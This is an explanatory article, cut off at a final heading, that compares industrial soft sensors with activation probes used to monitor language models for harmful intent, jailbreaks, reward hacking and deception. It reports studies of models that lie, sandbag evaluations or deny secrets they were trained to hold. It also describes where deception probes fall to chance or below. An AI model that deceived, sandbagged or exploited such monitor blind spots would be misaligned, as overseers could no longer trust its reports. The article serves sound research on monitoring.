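# Estimating hidden properties of AI models at run time, with lessons from industrial soft sensors

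## What soft sensors and activation monitors are

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure variable in an industrial plant from variables that are easy to measure. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills use soft sensors to estimate quantities such as product purity or paper moisture from continuous temperature and flow readings, because measuring those quantities directly requires a laboratory or an expensive instrument. Similarly, an activation monitor uses the numbers that a large language model computes while processing text to estimate properties that nobody can read off directly, such as harmful intent in a user's request or deception in the model's answer.

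Soft sensors and activation monitors both have to give an estimate immediately, long before anyone can check it against the true value. Engineers have about fifty years of experience with soft sensors, while accounts of activation monitors on commercial language models date mostly from 2026. Many of the problems that activation monitors can have may therefore have already occurred with soft sensors in industrial plants.

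### A soft sensor on a distillation column

A distillation column separates two liquids with different boiling points. Heat at the bottom drives vapour up through a stack of trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down the column. The vapour becomes richer from tray to tray in the lighter liquid, the one that boils more easily, until the product at the top is nearly pure.

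Suppose the customer wants 99 per cent purity. A technician takes a sample every few hours, and the laboratory reports the result some time later. Between samples the operators have no purity figure, and a tank can fill with substandard product before anyone notices. But the thermometers on the trays and the meters on the reflux and steam lines give readings every minute. A soft sensor uses these readings to estimate the purity every minute, and the laboratory result is then used to check and correct the estimate.

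Some instruments can analyse the product on the spot, but they typically had a delay of 10 to 20 minutes, and reliability was perhaps their greatest weakness, according to *Estimation of Distillation Compositions from Multiple Temperature Measurements Using Partial-Least-Squares Regression* (Mejdell and Skogestad, 1991). Plants commonly employed one person for every three gas chromatographs.

A single thermometer is an unreliable guide to the purity of the top product. With two components at constant pressure, the temperature at the top of the column fixes the purity exactly, but the two liquids in the column that Mejdell and Skogestad simulated boil only about 13 degrees apart. Their vapour-pressure data imply that a fall in purity from 99 to 98 per cent raises the boiling point of the top product by roughly a tenth of a degree, which measurement noise can easily hide. Temperatures nearer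 the middle of the column change much more, but they also change with the composition of the feed or the bottom product, so a steady temperature there does not guarantee a steady purity.

Their remedy was to use all 41 temperatures at once, in a linear formula:

y = Kθ

Here θ is the list of temperatures, y is the compositions of the top and bottom products (all as deviations from their normal values), and K is a table of 2 × 41 = 82 coefficients. Mejdell and Skogestad fitted K to 32 simulated runs in which they knew the compositions. They could not determine 82 coefficients independently, because neighbouring trays warm and cool together and only three things made the temperature profile vary: the feed, the top product and the bottom product. So they first compressed the temperatures into a few combinations and then fitted the compositions to those. The estimates remained good when the pressure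 changed and when the mixture had additional components, and a companion study on a pilot-scale column confirmed the simulation results.

### Physical equations or fitted data

The column also shows the two ways of building a soft sensor. An engineer can start from physics. A liquid mixture boils when the vapour pressures of its components, each weighted by its share of the liquid, add up to the total pressure P. If L and H are the vapour pressures of the pure light and heavy components at the measured temperature, the share x of the light component on a tray follows directly:

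x = (P − H) / (L − H)

A full model adds balances of mass and energy for every tray. It can be built without laboratory records, but it requires a lot of expert knowledge and tends to describe an idealised plant in a steady state. The alternative is to fit a formula to examples, as Mejdell and Skogestad did with K. Data-driven soft sensors of this type describe the plant as it runs, but Abusnina (2014) points out in *Gaussian Process Adaptive Soft Sensors and their Applications in Inferential Control Systems* that historical data cannot contain all the conditions the plant will encounter in future. Hybrids combine a physical model with a fitted correction.

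Activation monitors are almost entirely data-driven, because nobody has an equation for calculating harmful intent from a language model's activations the way purity can be calculated from vapour pressures.

Soft sensors grew out of a problem in process control. Weber and Brosilow (1972), in *The use of secondary measurements to improve control*, began from the fact that many plants could not economically measure product quality on line. They designed an estimator that predicts quality from a linear combination of process measurements, choosing the measurements so that noise and errors in the process model would disturb the estimate as little as possible. On a simulated column, an estimate from temperature, reflux and steam flow gave control comparable to that with instantaneous composition measurements, and far better than holding the temperature of any single stage constant. (Mejdell and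 Skogestad later left the flows out, having found that they did little for a steady-state estimate.)

Engineers called the approach inferential control, since the controller acts on an inferred value of the variable it regulates. Brosilow and Tong (1978), in *Inferential control of processes*, worked out the structure and dynamics of such control systems. The method existed by 1972, although the IEEE overview *Soft Sensors* places the origin of the concept in the 1980s. Plants later began storing their sensor readings in large databases, which made it easier to fit models to them. Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt (2009), in *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry*, described soft sensors as an established alternative to the traditional means of obtaining critical process variables.

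### Activations and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for every token, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector h, typically with thousands of entries. The software normally uses these numbers once and then discards them.

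A probe is a small classifier or regressor that developers train on activations to predict a property. The linear probe is the simplest kind. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the total. Each row of Mejdell and Skogestad's K does the same for the temperatures of the column. To turn the score into a decision, the developers choose a threshold T, and the monitor raises an alarm when s reaches T. An activation monitor, then, consists of the probe, its threshold and whatever the alarm triggers.

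To learn the weights, developers collect texts, label each as harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and save the activations. An optimiser then searches for the w and b that best separate the two groups, giving harmful texts high scores and harmless texts low ones. The language model does not change. A long text yields a score for each token, and the simplest way to score the whole text is to average them.

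Probes started as a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016). Researchers have used it mainly to test whether a network's activations carry information about, for example, a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still introduces it that way.

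Evidence for using probes as run-time monitors came some years later. In 2024 *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes could compete with strong text classifiers, which judge a conversation from its words alone, and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated, which is a good reason to use both. The following year Anthropic found that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. The probes added negligible computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

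### Error rates

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that do. In an invented example of nine exchanges, a probe gives the four harmful ones scores of 3.1, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones scores of 1.6, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1.

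| Threshold T | Harmful exchanges flagged | True-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold T makes the monitor catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. The monitor's operating point is its detection rate and false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

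Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on T, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random harmful exchange scores above a random harmless one. The four harmful and five harmless exchanges make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful scores 3.1 and 2.4 are higher than all five harmless scores, 1.2 is higher than four of them, and 0.3 is higher than three. The harmful exchange therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and chance level is 0.5. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, uses chance level as the baseline for its probes for harmful behaviour.

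The AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how well a probe will work in service, where nearly all traffic is harmless and the tolerable false-positive rate is tiny. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on its defences against jailbreaks, therefore sets every threshold so that the system refuses 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary chats before it compares a linear probe with larger classifiers. Testing whether any of the three thresholds in the table that catch something harmful meets that limit would take thousands of harmless examples, and the table has only five.

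### Who runs activation monitors in 2026

Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's main concern has been chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Because the first probe only escalates exchanges, it can have a higher false-alarm rate than a monitor that refuses outright. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes against misuse of Claude's cybersecurity skills.

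Other monitors watch the model rather than the user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating on the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents the probes as a way to detect cheating in real time.

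Demand for such monitors is likely to grow. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may stop working as models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

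### What corresponds to what

| | Soft sensor on a column | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | Purity of the product | Harmful intent, deception, reward hacking |
| Inputs | Process variables: temperatures, flows, pressures | Activations at one or more layers |
| Reference measurement | Laboratory assay | Labels from people or from another model |
| Fitted part | Coefficients K | Weights w and constant b |
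| Causes of drift | Catalyst ageing, fouling, new feed | Model updates, new kinds of traffic |
| Use of the output | Adjusting reflux or steam | Escalating, blocking or investigating |

These pairings are inferred from a similarity of form, and some are closer than others. Assays and labels match only loosely, since an assay measures a physical quantity and a label often records a judgement. The pace of drift also differs. When the catalyst in a reactor upstream of the column ages, the feed to the column changes gradually and the soft sensor's error grows slowly. A model update is more like replacing the column, because it changes the network's weights in one step, and the old w may then no longer pick out the property it was fitted to.

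Soft sensors and activation monitors differ most in what is hidden. In a distillation column, no instrument continuously measures the composition on each tray, and the thermometers used instead are subject to noise, fouling and offsets. Much of estimation theory deals with recovering an unknown value from such incomplete and noisy readings. Whoever runs a language model, by contrast, can record every activation at every layer for every token, and running the same text through the same model again gives the same numbers apart from small rounding differences. What these numbers mean is hidden. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but, as lists of raw numbers, are opaque to a human reader.

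A plant engineer can improve a poor estimate by installing another thermometer or filtering out noise. The developer of a probe already has all the readings, with very little noise, but doesn't know which combination of numbers goes with harmful intent and nothing else. Labelled examples only partly supply this knowledge. High accuracy shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations, but a probe can achieve it by detecting another feature that happened to accompany harm in the examples, such as a topic or a style of writing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors for language-model agents, cautions that even a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 may not have identified malicious content.

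## Defining the target property and finding a reference measurement for it

The reference measurement is an assay for a soft sensor and a label for an activation monitor. How trustworthy a label is depends on the property it records.

### What an assay can certify

The accuracy of the reference measurement limits the accuracy of a soft sensor, as Brunner, Siegl and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*. This limit can matter when the concentration of the substance of interest is low.

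Suppose a soft sensor's purity estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.4 percentage points, laboratory assays have one of 0.3, and the two errors are independent. The squares of the errors add (0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25), so the estimates and assays typically differ by 0.5 points. An engineer who sees only this difference can't tell how much of it comes from assay error. Even a perfect soft sensor would seem to have an error of 0.3 points. A soft sensor may be more accurate than the assay, but comparing it with single assays can't show this.

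Plants can cope with assays that are noisy, late and rare. Averaging four repeat analyses halves the random error. Engineers can largely deal with delay by recording when each sample was taken. If a technician draws a sample at 08:00 and the laboratory reports at 10:00, the engineer compares the result with the soft sensor's estimate for 08:00. Rarity is more of a problem. One sample every eight hours gives 90 results in a 30-day month, against 43,200 temperature readings at one a minute. Engineers therefore have to keep the number of fitted coefficients small and hold back some of the few results for testing.

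None of this removes a systematic error. If a chromatograph reads 0.2 points too high, it will do so every time the laboratory repeats the analysis. But a chemist can check the chromatograph against a mixture whose true composition is known because someone weighed out the ingredients. Regulators depend on a similar chain of checks, for example when the US Environmental Protection Agency has emission monitors tested against a prescribed reference method.

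A language model needs something to play the part of the assay, and ideally something to play the part of the weighed mixture too.

### Conversations that readers can label

Some properties are visible in the text, so a careful reader can label them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) targets one such property, whether a conversation is "high-stakes". A conversation is high-stakes if what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice.

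They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training data. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, involving the same kind of people. In one pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send to a chatbot, in four languages and in tones from casual to angry. It also rated every message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers removed messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or low confidence, and some with giveaway words such as "minor", which left about 8,000.

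The six test sets were doctors' reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, transcripts of models using software tools, and two collections of harmful requests. The best probes, reading one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these sets, although they had trained only on text generated by GPT-4o. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model that judged the text directly caught 55 per cent.

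GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so its labels served as the reference measurement. To check them, the researchers labelled 20 conversations from each set by hand, with two people labelling each conversation. These people agreed with GPT-4o on about 87 per cent of the labels and with each other on about 78 per cent. For one set of harmful requests, in which cultural background often matters, the figures were 75 and 58 per cent. GPT-4o thus seems to be about as good a judge of stakes as one careful person, but there is no more accurate measurement to settle the roughly one in five cases where people disagree.

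The AUROC has two further limits. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Any quirk in those criteria would affect both the training and test labels, so the test couldn't reveal it. A plant would have the same problem if it fitted and tested a soft sensor against the same miscalibrated chromatograph. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, but a deployed monitor has to score those too.

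### Deception and what the model believes

Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows it.

Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training data were simple factual statements, for example about the blue whale. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented each statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction had preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the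 probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

The training label therefore records an instruction, and nobody measured whether the model was deceiving anyone. The probe still did well on much richer material. In one test, a model acting as a trading agent uses inside information and then has to account for the trade to its boss. In another, a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.96 on such datasets, with at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

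The second figure has not held up. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the true-positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

The method also depends heavily on what "deceptive" means in the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. With the original wording, the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. On one of them, the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions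 about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, though that choice was made with hindsight.

"Deception" seems to cover several target properties. An engineer building a soft sensor for "quality" would first specify whether that meant purity, colour or moisture. Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them before they choose a probe.

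### Objections to the labels

Even with a narrower definition, someone must decide which examples meet it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test such a detector properly. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the probe paper. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

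Behavior that looks deceptive may be just a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning anything. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe something false. If a test set mixes reflexes with strategic deception, a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can recognize the strategic kind.

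The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it guards a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions in which it snapped to attention, then assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

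The third objection seems to me the most awkward for labelling, since it concerns belief itself: a prompt can change what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and the label "lie" is wrong.

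Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning, when the model writes that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this method is sound for current models but incomplete. It labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so a test that uses these labels can't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception the model has spelled out. The labels miss more deception as models write down less of their reasoning.

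### Liars' Bench

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for lies. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) did this in Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) give the benchmark's definition in *The Geometry of Lies*: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. The reference measurement is therefore the same model's answers without that pressure.

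*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for a layer about a fifth of the way through the network. The last column is a rough ceiling from probes that were trained on half of the same dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question about lying.

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | Linear probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
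|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Contradicting its own beliefs about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to know it | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Changing its usual answer to a hazardous question when the context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer that it knows | 0.14 | 0.94 |

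An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more likely to be deceptive than lies. The benchmark's own probe scored a similar 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B. On most of the seven datasets, probes of this type performed near chance when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

Al Zami and colleagues show how much the wording matters in the knowledge report. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies contain a denial of knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking replies for this denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that responds to the words of a denial can therefore score very well, or very badly if it responds in the opposite direction, without detecting lying in either case.

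They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main detectors built from role-play scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these replies, no better than the best of 1,000 random directions. A detector built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.79. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the detector may have picked up a difference in subject.

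Some of the benchmark's labels are also in dispute. The harm-pressure questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked the test with a model that had no refusal training, which flagged the official answers to about 30 per cent of the questions. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate. In the harm-pressure choice data for Llama, an automated check disagreed with the official answer in 34 per cent of the cases labelled lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest.

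A label can still be right when the key is wrong, because a lie contradicts the model's own belief. But a model that agreed with a wrong key may only have been guessing, in which case it had no belief to contradict. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results. Harm-pressure choice has the lowest ceiling in the table, and noisy labels could be one reason.

### Models with known secrets

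The nearest thing to a chemist's weighed mixture is a model trained to hold a particular secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, the word "smile" stood out clearly in one model that never said it. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), compared such internal methods with methods that use only the model's text, such as prompts designed to trick it into revealing the secret.

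A chemist knows what is in the mixture, but researchers who know what text they trained a model on don't necessarily know what it came to believe. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence for the supposed beliefs in most of them.

Cooney and colleagues tested for belief with tasks in which the secret matters but nobody asks about it. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model has to choose a masculine or feminine participle. An earlier model that had supposedly learned that its user was a woman still treated the user as a man 23 per cent of the time. The researchers trained 13 models of their own that reason in writing about their secrets and then deny them. The models whose secret was the user's gender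 acted on it in 60 per cent of the tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78 per cent when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, where chance is 0.5. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief.

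Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a method for determining what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detector. The test set therefore contains only lies that at least one method can already expose, and good results on it may not carry over to lies that none can yet detect.

### Checking belief by behaviour

Beliefs do have consequences that researchers can test. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B and checked whether the model used them in related tasks, held on to them under challenge, and represented them in its activations like true statements. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model that believes this should use 450 °F when writing software for a smart oven and allow for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

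Stating a false fact in a convincing system prompt made the model use it, but the model often gave it up in an argument. Training on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, produced beliefs that mostly survived four rounds of debate with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model is trained to adopt facts from its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the beliefs when challenged repeatedly.

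These results seem to conflict with Gemini's persistent belief that it was Qwen. Plausibility may partly explain the difference, since several models found the Qwen prompt far more believable than the MASK scenarios. Either way, researchers have to check whether a prompt changes a belief for each fact and each model.

The first two checks of Slocum and colleagues are more useful for certifying a probe than the third, which relies partly on linear probes. If one probe supplies the labels for another, the two may share the same error. The behavioural checks are also limited, because they show what the model believes in the settings tested, while a label must record what the model believed when it gave the suspect answer.

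### What a faulty reference does to the results

Label errors do the most damage when the target property is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 exchanges are deceptive, and the reference correctly labels 90 per cent of deceptive exchanges (its sensitivity) and 95 per cent of honest ones (its specificity). It labels 9 of the 10 deceptive exchanges and 49 or 50 of the 990 honest ones as deceptive, for a total of 58 or 59.

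A perfect monitor would flag the 10 deceptive exchanges and nothing else. Scored against the reference, it would appear to catch only 9 of the 58 exchanges labelled deceptive, or about 16 per cent. Its tenth alarm would count as false because the reference missed that exchange.

For a perfect monitor, the apparent true-positive rate is

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

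where p is the share of exchanges that are truly deceptive. The same reference looks far better on a test set with more deception in it:

| Truly deceptive, of 1,000 | Labelled deceptive | Apparent true-positive rate of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 58 | 15% |
| 100 | 135 | 67% |
| 500 | 475 | 95% |

Half of the examples in each of the high-stakes study's test sets were high-stakes, so mislabelling a few per cent of them hardly matters. In ordinary traffic, where high-stakes examples are rarer, the same error rate could produce more false high-stakes labels than true ones.

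A faulty reference can also make a bad monitor look good. A monitor that had learned to copy every mistake of the reference would appear perfect, but it would miss one deceptive exchange in ten and raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 exchanges. This is a risk when the same model labels both the training data and the test data.

Raising the reference's sensitivity to 100 per cent would barely help, because the perfect monitor would still appear to catch only 17 per cent of deceptive exchanges. Raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent would bring that figure to 90 per cent. Reviewers should therefore start by rechecking the exchanges that the reference labels as deceptive, and add any others that the monitor flags. In the example, that means rechecking about 59 exchanges instead of 1,000. They also need to recheck a random sample of the rest, since the monitor and the reference may have missed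 the same cases.

A panel of readers can recheck whether a conversation is high-stakes by rereading the transcript. Rereading can't identify deception when a lie and an honest denial use the same words. Reviewers would have to ask the model the question again in other settings and decide whether its answers there show what it believed the first time.

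## Testing whether the property can be recovered

Even perfect labels don't help if a sensor's readings are the same whether or not the target property is present. Control theory has a test for this, which plant engineers can run before collecting any data if they know how the plant behaves.

### Kalman's rank condition

The state of a system is the set of variables that, with future inputs, determine how it will behave. Suppose two disturbances hit a distillation column at the same moment and then fade. Their sizes x₁ and x₂ make up the state x, and the engineer has one thermometer. Each minute,

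x(k+1) = Ax(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

where k counts the minutes and y is the thermometer reading. The matrix A describes how the disturbances change from one minute to the next, and C describes how the thermometer responds to them. The system is observable if the readings over time determine the starting state x(0). The engineer can then calculate every later state from A.

The first reading is Cx(0). A minute later the state is Ax(0), so the second reading is CAx(0), the third is CA²x(0), and so on. With n state variables, the first n readings together give

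Y = Ox(0)

where Y is the list of readings and O, the observability matrix, has the rows C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can choose from it so that none is a combination of the others. If O has rank n, only one starting state fits the readings. If the rank is lower, there is some non-zero v for which Ov = 0, so x(0) and x(0) + v give identical readings. Taking readings for longer doesn't help, because by the Cayley-Hamilton theorem Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of A, so later readings only add rows that are combinations of those already in O. The system is therefore observable exactly when O has rank n, which is Rudolf Kalman's condition.

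Take A = diag(0.9, 0.5), a matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first disturbance keeps 90 per cent of its size each minute and the second keeps 50 per cent. If the thermometer responds only to the first, C = [1 0] and, with a semicolon between rows,

O = [1 0; 0.9 0]

The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and x₂ stays hidden. If the thermometer responds equally to both disturbances, C = [1 1] and

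O = [1 1; 0.9 0.5]

which has rank 2. One reading gives only the sum of the disturbances, but they fade at different rates, so a second reading separates them:

x₂ = [0.9y(0) − y(1)] / 0.4

Now let the disturbances fade at almost the same rate, with A = diag(0.9, 0.89). The rank is still 2 and the test still passes. But the divisor shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01, and the formula becomes

x₂ = 90y(0) − 100y(1)

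If both disturbances start at 1, the readings are 2 and 1.79, and the formula correctly gives x₂ = 180 − 179 = 1. If the second reading is too high by just 0.01, the formula gives 180 − 180 = 0, as if the disturbance were absent. When the two readings have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in x₂ is √(90² + 100²), or about 134.5, times as large. More readings help, but even with infinitely many, the error would be about 9 times as large as that of a single reading, because the disturbances fade away while the noise doesn't. The rank condition shows only whether recovery is possible, so engineers also have to check how large the weights in the recovery formula are.

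A hidden variable can be harmless if it decays to zero on its own. A system is *detectable* if this is true of every part of the state that the readings miss. With A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and C = [1 0], the hidden disturbance in x₂ halves every minute, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten minutes, so assuming that x₂ is zero soon becomes nearly correct. A Kalman filter can therefore work on a system that is only detectable. If the 0.5 were 1 or more, the hidden disturbance would persist or grow, and the error in the estimate would never shrink.

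### Recovering one quantity

A soft sensor seldom needs the whole state. Let z = Fx be the quantity of interest, where F picks it out of the state. The system is *functionally observable* if the readings determine z, whatever the starting state. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, give the rank test for this:

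rank of O with F added as extra rows = rank of O

If the rank stays the same, each row of F is a combination of the rows of O. Then F = GO for some table of weights G, so z = GOx(0) = GY. The engineer gets z by applying the weights G to the readings. Kalman's condition is the special case in which F picks out every state variable.

| A | C | Quantity wanted | Rank of O | Rank with F added | Noise multiplied by |
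|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.9, 0.5) | [1 0] | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| diag(0.9, 0.5) | [1 0] | x₂ | 1 | 2 | not recoverable |
| diag(0.9, 0.5) | [1 1] | x₂ | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| diag(0.9, 0.89) | [1 1] | x₂ | 2 | 2 | 134.5 |
| diag(0.9, 0.89) | [1 1] | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last column assumes two readings. In the first row, one variable is hidden and the other is easy to recover. In the last row, the first reading is the sum of the disturbances, so the system that made x₂ so hard to estimate gives that sum with no extra noise.

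A common shortcut checks the rank separately for each of the system's characteristic rates (the eigenvalues of A). Montanari and colleagues show that this shortcut can wrongly pass a system. Their counterexample amounts to a vehicle with constant acceleration that carries only an accelerometer. Its readings can't determine the speed, because the starting speed is unknown. The shortcut passes this system, although the rank test with O correctly fails it.

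An activation monitor also needs only one quantity, a score for harmful intent or deception, and doesn't have to reconstruct everything else the model is computing. But the operator can't run the rank test on a language model. The network isn't linear, and although the operator can record every activation, nobody knows F.

The definition still carries over to nonlinear systems, for which *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) requires that two different values of z never produce the same readings. A developer can check a target property against this requirement by looking for two cases that differ in the property but give the monitor identical inputs.

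A probe cannot always recover a user's intent from a model's activations. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question about the same substance, and the model then computes the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) derives upper limits on how often any decoder can recover a speaker's intended meaning from a representation of the words, including a language model's hidden states. Part of the uncertainty can be resolved only by context outside the text. A monitor for "harmful intent" can therefore at best estimate how likely such intent is, given the conversation. A probe may still be able to detect whether the *model* is deceptive, because the model's activations can differ even when its words are the same.

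### An observer who sees only the text

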